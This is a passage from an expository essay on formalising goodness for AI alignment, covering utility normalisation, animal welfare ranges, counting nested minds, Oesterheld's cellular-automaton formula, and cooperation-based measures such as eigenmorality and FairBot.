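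MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance normalisation because they think it comes closest to giving everyone an "equal say". They mostly discuss how to compromise between moral theories, but compromising between people is a problem of the same form. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a kind of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that sorts all actions into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. Range normalisation gives both theories the same range, so a lie is as bad on the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, and Sophie mustn't lie even to save her family from a murderer. A person who sees every option as either perfect or terrible gets the same kind of advantage.

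Both methods also depend on which options we include. Suppose A comes in two versions that differ only in the colour of the paperwork. If we normalise by standard deviation, the standard deviations over the five options are 0.475 and 0.490, and B now beats A by 2.25 to 2.11. Range normalisation is unaffected by duplicates but sensitive to extreme options. If we add an option E that nobody wants, worth 0 to person 1 and −1 to person 2, person 2's other utilities are compressed to between 0.5 and 1, and A beats B by 1.5 to 1.1.

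We could avoid this by normalising once over every option a person might ever face, instead of separately for each decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend doing so, partly because separate normalisation can favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. But variance normalisation then needs a weight for each possible option, and they use a decision-maker's prior probabilities as the weights. An unlabelled record of particles doesn't specify whose prior probabilities to use.

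In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong describes a joint search for a principled method, which he says failed "in a certain sense". He adds that any method is vulnerable to lying if it gives more than one person a say and never picks an option that is worse for everyone. In the original table, for example, person 1 could turn B's victory under range normalisation into a three-way tie by claiming to value B at 0 instead of 0.1.

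Persons 1 and 2 make the same choices on every scale, so their behavior can't show which method is right. The methods express different ideas of equal treatment, such as giving equal importance to everyone's best and worst outcomes or giving everyone similar influence over decisions. Someone could also reject both and say that a person with unusually intense feelings should have more influence. These are moral disagreements, and anyone who builds a scale into a formula takes a side in them. Some solutions to bargaining problems need no common scale, but they require other assumptions.

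### Humans, shrimp and thermostats

Range normalisation becomes much less plausible when agents are very different. If a thermostat is an agent, warming its room from the worst temperature to the best would count as much as moving a person from the worst possible life to the best. We can correct this by giving each being a moral weight m:

G = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the utility of being i on the 0-to-1 scale.

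The simplest proposal is to give every agent the same weight, m = 1. This leaves no room for favouritism and doesn't require measuring minds. But whose interests count then depends entirely on the definition of an agent. A small change in that definition could give thermostats or trillions of insects the same weight as people, or give dogs no weight at all.

Another proposal is to weight beings by their capacity for experience. Two animals may both want to escape from pain, but if one can suffer far more intensely, its escape seems to matter more. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated "welfare ranges", which compare how much welfare different animals are capable of. According to its *Welfare Range Estimates*, the project ran from May 2021 to October 2022 and reviewed the evidence for over 90 traits in 11 farmed species. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* gives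 the results as about 52% of the human range for pigs and 33% for chickens. The tables in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* also take into account the chance that an animal feels nothing at all, and their medians for these two animals are almost the same.

| Animal | Median | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.512 | 0.484 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.327 | 0.326 | 0.002 to 0.856 |
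| Octopus | 0.238 | 0.349 | 0.004 to 1.527 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0 to 0.449 |
| Shrimp | 0.029 | 0.190 | 0 to 1.095 |

On the median figures, three chickens count for slightly less than one human. For shrimp, the choice of average matters a lot, since one human equals about 34 shrimp by the median but only about five by the mean. The ranges are so wide because the evidence is indirect. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that many of the traits researchers know least about are those that concern feelings, and that they know less about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates. The results also depend on the underlying theory of welfare. Faunalytics' *How Much Do Animals Feel* calls them working estimates.

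Even with perfect estimates, this proposal would still rely on "experience", a high-level word with no accepted definition in terms of matter. It also seems to imply that a person who feels things more deeply than her neighbour should count for more, which is why Karni and Weymark doubt that a ranking that reflects such differences would be morally appealing.

Counting neurons is much closer to physics, because neurons are cells that we can identify. More neurons plausibly allow richer experience, but an African elephant has about three times as many as a human, most of them in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. A honeybee has about a million neurons to a human's 86 billion, which gives it a weight of about 0.00001, some 6,000 times lower than the median in the table. Using the square root of that ratio would give a bee about 0.003, and facts about neurons don't determine which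 formula to use. A computer has no neurons, so this method would give it a weight of zero even if it could suffer. Brain size is easier to measure but even less informative, because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons in different species.

We could also weight beings by their degree of agency. Oesterheld weights each possible utility function by the probability that it is the system's goal, so a meaningless lump of matter should have almost no influence. This is attractive because it reuses the calculation that identified the agents and avoids a sharp cut-off. But the probability that something has a goal doesn't measure how much that goal matters. In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon had odds of 940 to 1 in favour of being an agent, which would give it a weight of 0.999. A newborn baby in pain,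 who can do little to pursue any goal, might get less. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total.

### Copies, parts and nations

Formulas like these also require a rule for counting beings. Suppose a program has a moral weight of 0.01 and someone runs a million copies of it. If every copy counts, together they weigh as much as 10,000 people, so anyone who can afford enough computers can outweigh a town. If identical copies count only once, mistreating a second copy adds nothing to the total harm as long as the first gets the same treatment. Changing a single memory would then make the second copy count in full.

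Overlapping systems are harder to count. When a person burns her hand, she and her brain both seem to be in pain. We can avoid counting this pain twice by counting painful states instead of the systems that have them, since only one such state occurs. But suppose two people's brains are connected so that they share all the sensations of one hand and nothing else. If someone hits that hand with a hammer, there may be only one painful state, but two people are in agony, and it seems wrong to count only one of them. A possible compromise is to say that a pain matters partly because of what it does to the rest of a mind. The hammer blow disrupts two almost entirely separate minds, while the burn disrupts only one, which the person and her brain share. A formal version of this compromise would have to measure how much two minds overlap.

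Nations raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (Tomasik, 2015) discusses a thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to carry out the functions of a brain's parts. If a mind depends only on how information is processed, the country now has a mind, and its citizens are still conscious. We could count both the citizens and the country, but China without one citizen who plays a minor role would work almost as well, so we would have to decide whether that is another mind. If a nation can be conscious, we can also ask whether each state, city and household is conscious, and whether a corporate merger reduces the number of minds.

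Tomasik considers several rules and finds fault with each. Counting only the largest minds ignores the citizens and might leave only the universe to count. Counting only the smallest ignores the collective mind, and the smallest minds may be neurons or atoms. Counting every subset of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe gives 2^(10⁸⁰) systems, including one made of half your brain and half of a stranger's.

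A more promising rule sets out a template for the processing involved in each kind of feeling, and counts only the smallest systems that match a template. Your body plus some air in front of your face would not count separately, because your body matches without the air. But someone has to write the templates, and a short list could leave out strange minds that matter. For now, Tomasik uses a method he calls "hacky", in which he picks out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level of organisation and weights them by how sentient they seem.

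Tomasik also believes that every subsystem of the universe is conscious to some degree, so even very simple systems may count a little. He draws on Dennett's account, in which consciousness consists of many processes spread over space and time, with no single location in the brain and no principled boundary between the processes and their surroundings. Simpler systems have simpler versions of these processes, so any line between conscious and unconscious systems looks arbitrary.

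The lack of a sharp line between conscious and unconscious things doesn't show that everything is conscious. If each coffee cup in a row has slightly more sugar than the last, nobody can say which is the first sweet one, but the cup without sugar isn't even slightly sweet. Similarly, as we consider simpler and simpler things, consciousness might fade to nothing well before we get to atoms.

Tomasik suggests that if animal-like agents are vastly more sentient than other systems, we can mostly focus on them. That works only if moral weight falls faster than the number of systems rises as we consider simpler ones. Otherwise, even tiny weights could dominate the total. Suppose each atom counted only 10⁻⁶⁰ as much as a person. Together, 10⁸⁰ atoms would count more than ten billion times as much as everyone alive. This would affect our decisions only if we could make things better or worse for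 atoms, since anything our choices don't change cancels out when we compare outcomes.

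## A complete definition tried out in a cellular automaton

Oesterheld published a formula in *Synthese* in 2016 that is meant to handle every step of the task. It takes a complete physical history with no labels and returns a number for how good that history is. The history takes place in a cellular automaton, a toy world of cells that change according to a fixed rule.

The best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Otherwise the cell is off at the next step. Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules don't determine whether the glider is an agent that wants to get where it seems to be going.

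Oesterheld allows any countable collection of cells, each with finitely many states, and any fixed rule that turns one state of the whole world into the next. A history gives the state of the world at every step. A structure is a particular pattern on a finite set of cells, which don't have to be next to each other. He chose automata because they are much easier to handle than real physics, and because they free us from moral intuitions we formed for our own lives.

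### Players outside the game

Harsanyi's theorem starts with a list of people and their utility functions. Oesterheld objects that game theory, and the economics built on it, treat agents as if they stood outside the physical world, like people playing a board game. The players aren't on the board, and the rules define winning but can't affect how the players think. But real agents are made of the same matter as everything else. Wine changes how someone reasons, and processes in her body determine what she wants. Treating agents as outside the world therefore leaves open which objects matter morally and what each object's utility function is.

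This means that a definition of goodness can't start with Harsanyi's theorem, even though his mathematics holds whatever the agents are made of.

### From a structure to a total

Oesterheld suggests thinking about how we would study a very odd organism. We could put it in different surroundings and see what it does to them. If some quantity keeps rising, perhaps the organism wants it to rise. But entropy rises with or without the organism, so a rising quantity is good evidence of a goal only if few other structures would have raised it as much. Some goals also seem unlikely from the start because they are so complicated. Bayes' rule combines these considerations:

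P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the event that a particular structure exists at a particular step, and u is a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history. P(u) is the prior probability of u, and Oesterheld suggests using the simplicity prior. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure at that step if it wanted to maximise u. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) · P(u) over all utility functions, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

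The chooser is imaginary. Oesterheld accepts that the world contains only the structure, with no further fact about its "true intentions", so he treats "this structure has goal u" as equivalent to "something with goal u chose this structure". This turns the intentional stance into a calculation, but it blurs the difference between having a goal and being useful for one. A hammer is a much better choice than a random lump for someone who wants to drive in nails, so the formula may attribute that goal to the hammer.

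For a small example, consider a structure of four cells, each on or off, so that it has 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. Suppose there are only three candidate utility functions. The first gives every history the same number, so it represents not caring about anything. The second gives 1 to histories in which a distant cell A eventually turns on, and 0 to all others. The third does the same for another cell, B.

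All 16 patterns are equally good for an agent that doesn't care. Suppose two patterns give the best chance of turning on A, eight give the best chance of turning on B, and the structure's actual pattern is in both groups. If the imaginary chooser picks at random among the best patterns, the probabilities are as follows.

| Goal | Prior P(u) | Best patterns | P(s \| u) | Prior × P(s \| u) | Posterior P(u \| s) |
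|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 16 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/6 |
| A turns on | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2/3 |
| B turns on | 1/4 | 8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 3/16, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. The wish for A has by far the largest share because so few patterns serve it this well.

The structure's welfare in a history h is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

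U(s, h) = Σ_u P(u | s) · u(h)

Two histories both contain this structure. In one, A turns on and B doesn't, so the wishes contribute 2/3. In the other, only B turns on, and they contribute 1/6. The first utility function is constant, so it adds the same amount to both and doesn't affect the comparison. The history where A turns on is therefore better for the structure by 1/2.

Goodness is the sum of welfare over every step i and every structure s that exists at that step:

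G(h) = Σ_i Σ_s Σ_u P(u | s) · u(h)

The definition counts every structure rather than first picking out the agents. Oesterheld relies on constant utility functions being the only ones with a high probability for meaningless structures.

Because the definition sums over steps, an agent that lasts twice as long counts twice as much. The wishes of the dead also count, because each utility function covers the whole history. If a woman wants her letters burned after her death and her executor publishes them, the publication lowers her welfare at every moment when she had the wish.

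### Choices inside the formula

The formula is easily short enough, and it doesn't mention people or happiness. But it depends on what a "roughly rational" agent would choose, and philosophers disagree about that. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the box. So a structure that takes both boxes is a good choice for getting money according to causal decision theory, but a bad one according to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld says that specifying P(s | u) seems to require resolving this dispute.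 The formula also assumes that structures are good at getting what they want, an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify, as the planner-and-reward result shows.

Oesterheld describes the priors as "ultimately subjective", and small changes in them can reverse the verdict on which history is better. If describing the wish for A takes three more bits in another programming language, the prior weight of that wish falls by a factor of eight. The posteriors then become 2/5 for no goal, 1/5 for A and 2/5 for B, which makes the history with B the better one.

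Changing the scale of a utility function can also reverse the ranking of the two histories. If the third utility function gave 5 instead of 1 when B turned on, the history with B would be worth 5/6 and the history with A 2/3. Oesterheld says he ignores the problem of interpersonal comparison, or hopes that using the same procedure for everyone is fair enough. He mentions that utilities between 0 and 1 would allow normalisation.

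Even then, someone would have to choose the constant for structures that don't care about anything. Suppose we can turn an indifferent lump of matter into an agent whose wishes are half fulfilled, which gives it a utility of 0.5. The change improves the world if the lump's constant is 0 and makes it worse if the constant is 1. The constant cancels only when we compare histories that contain the same structures, so whoever chooses it has to decide whether creating a moderately satisfied agent is good.

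### Infinite sums

Oesterheld points out two problems with the total. It can be infinite if the world runs forever, or even in a single step if the grid is infinite. In other cases, it may depend on the order of addition. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.693, but the same numbers add up to about 0.347 if we take two negative terms after each positive one.

He partly solves this by subtracting one history's welfare from the other's at each step, then adding up the differences. Suppose two histories each produce 1 unit of welfare per step, except that the first produces 3 units at the start. Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 2, so the first history is better. This doesn't work if one history produces 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other produces 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because the differences are 2, −2, 2, −2, … and their running total alternates between 2 and 0 forever.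 Oesterheld says such histories are arguably incomparable, or approximately equally good.

The formula is also incomputable, even for a simulated automaton, because it sums over all possible utility functions and relies on the simplicity prior. Applying it to our universe would require knowing everything about every particle and translating the formula into real physics. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the formula is exactly defined even though it can't be computed, but its results are hard to check against clear cases.

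### Small agents and empty worlds

Oesterheld says incomputability makes it hard to find out whether trivial agents would dominate the total. But we can work out simple cases by hand, and they suggest he is right to worry.

The formula can count the same preference many times, because the pattern on any subset of cells is a structure. Suppose we add to the four-cell structure one neighbouring cell that has no effect on A or B. There are now 32 possible patterns, and the numbers of best choices double to 32, 4 and 16. Every P(s | u) halves, so the posteriors don't change. The five-cell structure therefore has the same preferences as the four-cell one, and the formula counts both. If there are 20 such idle cells nearby, they have 2²⁰ subsets, and adding any of these to the four-cell structure gives a structure with the same preferences, so the formula counts the wish for A more than a million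 times.

This favours small agents, because they leave more cells idle. If two agents are each in a block of 24 cells, and one uses 4 cells while the other uses 14, the smaller agent counts 2²⁰/2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* describes a tension between weighing the sides of a moral disagreement by their power and weighing them by their numbers. Oesterheld's formula weighs by numbers, but it counts overlapping patterns instead of individuals.

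Another problem is that goals can be trivial. McGregor and colleagues showed that every system's behaviour is optimal for some goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that any variable representing a mechanism in a causal model can count as an agent if every utility function is allowed. Oesterheld relies on the simplicity prior to penalise goals tailored to one structure, and this penalty is large enough to solve the problem for a jumbled pattern of 1,000 cells.

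The penalty is much weaker for orderly patterns. Suppose all 1,000 cells are off. An indifferent agent would choose this pattern with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent that wanted as few cells as possible to be on at that step would almost certainly choose it, and describing this goal might take only 50 bits. The formula therefore implies that an empty patch almost certainly prefers to be empty, or something similar. In a finite Game of Life where every cell is off forever, the formula gives every large structure a preference of this kind, and all these preferences are satisfied. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this world seems to score close to the highest possible total.

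If we changed the formula to count only goals about the world outside the structure, it would exclude some of the most important wishes, such as a patient's wish to be free of pain.

### Later attempts

The formula seems to have attracted little published criticism, but Oesterheld himself proposed a variant in an unreviewed 2018 preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*. Under the original formula, a mother who wants her child to be safe is worse off if the child is in danger, even if she never finds out. The variant instead measures how far agents *believe* their preferences are fulfilled. It replaces u(h) with E[u(h) | s], the average utility over the histories in which a structure like s might exist. For example, Anna wants above all to preserve the environment, and her brain contains memories of statistics, trips to the Arctic and talks with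 experts. If brains with such memories usually occur in worlds where the environment is in a bad state, the variant counts her as unhappy.

Oesterheld concedes that this assumes too much rationality. Bob might know enough to work out that his chance of dying in a car crash next year is 0.01%, but put it at 0.0001% because he thinks he is an unusually good driver. The variant underestimates his happiness because it uses what someone could infer from his brain instead of what he believes. A better method might look only at the algorithm an organism carries out, but Oesterheld notes that it is hard to say which computation a physical system is performing.

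*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents another complete definition, written as a program. Its inputs are a full causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, so the agents are chosen in advance, and animals and children are excluded. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal processes, compresses its behaviour well, and interprets the brain charitably. It then works out what the person would value after changing in ways that meet her own standards for deciding, and combines the results for everyone. The brain's internal processes give the program more evidence than behaviour alone, but "charity" is a normative assumption about how rational people are.

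The only uncomputable part is Kolmogorov complexity. A finite approximation could replace it, but the running time would still be astronomical. When the post was written, about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones.

A discussion under *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* raised two problems with how the program combined people's values. The program ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. The compromise could also change if the program merged two outcomes that everyone agreed were the same, a weakness it shares with variance normalisation. The program's creator accepted the first point and planned to rank lotteries instead. The reply to the second was that this version takes the division of the world into outcomes as given.

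The search for definitions is still at an early stage. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as something they could help find.

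## Defining goodness by who cooperates with whom

Oesterheld's formula needs a utility function for every structure in the world. A less demanding idea is to look only at how agents treat one another and call an agent good if it helps other agents that do the same. Game theorists have studied helping and harming for decades with the prisoner's dilemma, which people have used to build several exact definitions of goodness.

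### The prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The most common payoffs are as follows, with Ana's first.

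| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben is in the same position. If they both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

These numbers are utilities, not sums of money or years of freedom, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) emphasises. If Ana could go free by betraying Ben but would feel terrible about his 20-year sentence, she may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. So before we look for cooperation in a record of particles, we have to find the agents and work out what they prefer.

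When the same two players meet many times, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for this repeated game and had every program play every other. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, beat the 13 other entries. It cooperates on the first turn and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit for Tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 entries and matches of unknown length. He thought it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates promptly, returns to cooperation if its partner does, isn't designed to outscore its partner, and is easy to understand.

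Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a single match. Against a program that always defects, it gets 199 points over 200 turns and its opponent gets 204. But two copies of Tit for Tat get 600 each. Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournament because it scored very well with cooperative partners and lost only narrowly to the others.

Tit for Tat's success depends on the other entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of its 63 entries. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the time, and a more elaborate variant won 31%. They found that the original field was especially favourable to Tit for Tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents.

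Doing well in a tournament is also different from being good. A group of programs can recognise each other by a prearranged sequence of moves, then cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. If the group is big enough, it will beat Tit for Tat, but few people would admire it. Danielson (2010), in *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT*, notes that even Tit for Tat has been criticised on moral grounds, in the Sermon on the Mount and by Rapoport himself.

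### Eigenmorality

In *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a moral person as one who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. His proposed measure of how moral a player is ignores the player's winnings.

This definition is attractive partly because it is very short and isn't specific to humans. It could apply to companies, aliens or computer programs, as long as we can tell when they cooperate. For example, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses two measures based on it, among other tools, to study how language models play against 240 older strategies.

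Defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people looks circular, because we need to know who is moral before we can work out who is moral. Aaronson took the solution from the way early search engines ranked web pages. Google's PageRank counts a page as important if important pages link to it, which is circular in the same way. In Aaronson's method, every player starts with the same number of credits. In each round, a player's new total is the sum of the other players' credits, each multiplied by how much the player cooperated with them. After many rounds, the proportions between the totals usually settle.

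In symbols, let C_ij be how much player i cooperated with player j, and m_i be player i's moral score. The scores have settled down when

Σⱼ C_ij mⱼ = λ mᵢ

for every player i, with the same number λ throughout. A list of scores with this property is an eigenvector of the table C, and λ is its eigenvalue. Aaronson uses the principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this out in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (2014). His program measured one player's cooperation with another by the fraction of turns on which it cooperated. In the version that Aaronson and Singer-Clark call "eigenjesus", this measure runs from 0 to 1, so cooperating with a bad player can never lower your score. In "eigenmoses", it runs from −1 to 1, so a player who never cooperates with you gets −1 for it, and you gain by defecting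 against players with negative scores.

*Calculate Morality Metrics*, a page in the manual of the Axelrod software library, gives an example with four players. One of them, Grudger, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

| Player | Eigenjesus (0 to 1) | Eigenmoses (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always defects | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit for Tat | 0.58 | 0.60 |
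| Grudger | 0.58 | 0.60 |

In the eigenjesus column, the unconditional cooperator does no better than Tit for Tat, because the only extra player it cooperates with is the defector, whose score is 0. In the eigenmoses column, cooperating with the defector subtracts about 0.37 from the cooperator's total, while refusing to cooperate adds about 0.37 to Tit for Tat's. The totals, which include each player's contribution from playing against itself, are about 1.20 for the cooperator and 1.94 for Tit for Tat. Each is about 3.2 times the player's own score, as the equation requires.

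Singer-Clark's tournament had a larger mix of programs. Under eigenjesus, the program that always cooperates came first and the one that always defects came last, which is mathematically unavoidable. Tit for Tat was in the middle, and more generous versions of it ranked higher. Under eigenmoses, Tit for Two Tats, a more patient version of Tit for Tat, came first. Tit for Tat came sixth, and the program that always cooperates fell below the median. The program that always defects came last again, though this wasn't mathematically guaranteed.

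Aaronson thinks these results fit people's intuitions fairly well. The two rankings also match a real moral disagreement. Someone who loves and supports an unrepentant armed robber may seem admirable for her loyalty or blameworthy for helping him continue. Singer-Clark presents the measures as ways to state different moral views precisely, and doesn't say which ranking is right.

### Ninety-eight against two

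Aaronson also describes a case where both measures give badly wrong results. Out of 100 players, 98 always cooperate with each other and always defect against the other 2, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2 cooperate with each other and defect against the 98.

Suppose we use the scale from 0 to 1, everyone starts with one credit, and everyone counts as cooperating with themselves. After one round, each member of the majority has 98 credits and each member of the minority has 2. After two rounds, they have 9,604 and 4. The ratio between them grows by a factor of 49 each round, so the minority's share shrinks towards zero. In the principal eigenvector, all 98 members of the majority have the same positive score and the other 2 have exactly 0.

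On the scale from −1 to 1, let a be the score of each majority member and b the score of each minority member. The equation becomes

λa = 98a − 2b
λb = 2b − 98a

The right-hand sides are opposites, so b = −a, which means each minority member's score is the negative of each majority member's. Substituting this into the first line gives λa = 100a, so the eigenvalue is 100. Under this measure, the 98 in the majority are good and the 2 in the minority are evil.

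But both groups are kind to their own members and cruel to everyone else, and they differ only in size. If the groups had 50 members each, the eigenjesus procedure would give everyone the same score. If one person then changed sides, the 49 left in the smaller group would score 0.

The eigenmoses equation doesn't determine which group is good. It requires b = −a, but a can be negative, so scores that make the 2 good and the 98 evil also satisfy it. Giving everyone the same number of credits at the start favours the majority. If only the minority started with credits, its members would end up with the positive scores. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with preferences, where reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward left a person's behaviour unchanged.

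The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that the measure can't distinguish a persecuted minority from an equally large crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes, because the table C records how often people defected but not who defected first. Aaronson suggests requiring that a moral agent initiate defection only against those it has good reason to believe are immoral. Under this rule, the 98 would count as immoral if they attacked first for no reason except the shape of people's noses. The definition would also need rules for when to forgive and a formal account of "good reason to believe". Aaronson expects that some improved version could match most people's intuitions about repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but he doesn't claim this for abortion or gun control.

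Even if the measure were repaired, we couldn't use its scores to compare one world with another, because an eigenvector gives only the players' scores relative to each other. On the 0-to-1 scale, 100 players who cooperate with everyone 10% of the time get the same scores as 100 players who always cooperate. We could tell these two worlds apart by their eigenvalues, which are 10 and 100. But on the −1-to-1 scale, the world with the persecuted minority has the same eigenvalue, 100, as a world where everyone is kind to everyone. No measure that uses only rates of cooperation can distinguish a flourishing community from one that cooperates just as much while all its members are dying of a painful disease.

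### Is it still useful?

The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Goldstein independently thought of a similar scheme. In her book *Plato at the Googleplex*, a Google programmer tells Plato that a version of PageRank could define justice by combining millions of people's moral judgements. Plato gets him to see that choosing between versions of PageRank already involves moral choices. Aaronson agrees, and says that choosing between eigenjesus, eigenmoses and the many other versions of his own measure is also a moral judgement.

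He replies that Google's engineers also needed some idea of what makes a page important before they could design or test their rankings, yet the rankings were useful enough to change the world. An imperfect measure of morality might also be useful.

This is a good defence of eigenmorality as a tool. Someone who gets a silly search result can ignore it, and the engineers can adjust the formula. But a formal definition of goodness is supposed to settle every case without further human judgement, so nobody would overrule it when it condemned the 2. People might also behave differently once they knew the formula. Aaronson raises this problem for a related proposal, which would weight people's political opinions by how much others trust them. If the only reason to declare trust is to influence the result, people will declare whatever helps their side.

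Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that a player's eigenmorality depends on who else is playing, that the measures don't account for mistakes or timing, and that it isn't clear how to extend them to games where neither move is obviously kind. They instead average a player's behaviour over every possible opponent whose next move depends only on the player's last one. They calculate four scores: how often the player cooperates, how reliably it avoids being the first to break off mutual cooperation, how much better it treats cooperators than defectors, and how often it copies its opponent.

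All four scores are negatively correlated with success in the game, two of them strongly. The apparent conflict with Axelrod's results comes from the different opponents. Many of Axelrod's entrants rewarded cooperation. Here, every opponent of this type is equally likely, and half of them respond to kindness by cooperating less, so kindness doesn't help on average. Averaging over all opponents keeps a player's score from depending on which opponents are present, but it relies on a choice to count the player's treatment of very strange opponents as much as its treatment of ordinary ones.

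### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can avoid the circularity in another way. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues study programs that play the game only once. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots play each other, each one's move depends on the other's. If they tried to simulate each other, they would never finish. But they look for proofs instead, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they will cooperate. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the system can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate,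 which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both FairBots will find the proof.

A FairBot treats an opponent the same way whether that opponent has 97 allies or none. It also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

The method doesn't rank programs by goodness, though. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, while a variant called PrudentBot defects against it, because defecting gives PrudentBot a payoff of 5 instead of 3 without risking retaliation. PrudentBot is arguably the better player, but its treatment of a harmless opponent looks more like exploitation than justice. The proofs also cover only the two players and ignore anyone else their cooperation might harm.

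### Defection in other games

All of these methods start with moves that already have the labels "cooperate" and "defect". *What counts as defection?* tries to define the second label for any game with finitely many players. It calls an action a defection if it increases the player's own payoff but reduces the weighted total of everyone's payoffs:

uᵢ(new) > uᵢ(old) and Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ(new) < Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ(old)

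Here "old" is what everyone was going to do, "new" is the same except for player i's action, and the α's are weights for the players.

The definition gives the right answer in the standard case. If Ana and Ben are both cooperating and Ana defects, she gains 2 while Ben loses 3. With equal weights, the total falls from 6 to 5, so her move counts as a defection. The definition also covers overfishing a lake and selling secrets as a spy. If everyone has the same payoffs, nobody can gain at the others' expense, so the definition correctly makes defection impossible.

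Under the same formula with equal weights, defection is impossible when the payoffs always add up to the same total. So if Ana steals Ben's sandwich and enjoys it exactly as much as he would have, she hasn't defected. But if Ben is already defecting and Ana stops cooperating to protect herself, that counts as defection, because her payoff rises from 0 to 1 while the total falls from 5 to 2. Under Eigenmoses, the same move would often count in her favor.

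Whether an act is a defection also depends on the weights. If Ana's interests count more than one and a half times as much as Ben's, her betrayal of him increases the weighted total and isn't a defection. *What counts as defection?* takes the weights as given, perhaps from a social agreement or a bargain, and assumes that we can compare payoffs between players. A definition of goodness was supposed to supply both the moral weights and the comparisons between people.

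### Morality as a set of solutions

Cooperation may explain morality even if no single formula captures it. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. Godfrey (2024), in *Universals of Morality (without God)*, lists seven kinds of behaviour that Curry and his colleagues say people everywhere judge to be good: helping relatives, being loyal to your group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, sharing fairly and respecting property. The Tit for Tat strategy returns favours in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Respect for property solves a different problem by sparing people a fight over every object that two of them want.

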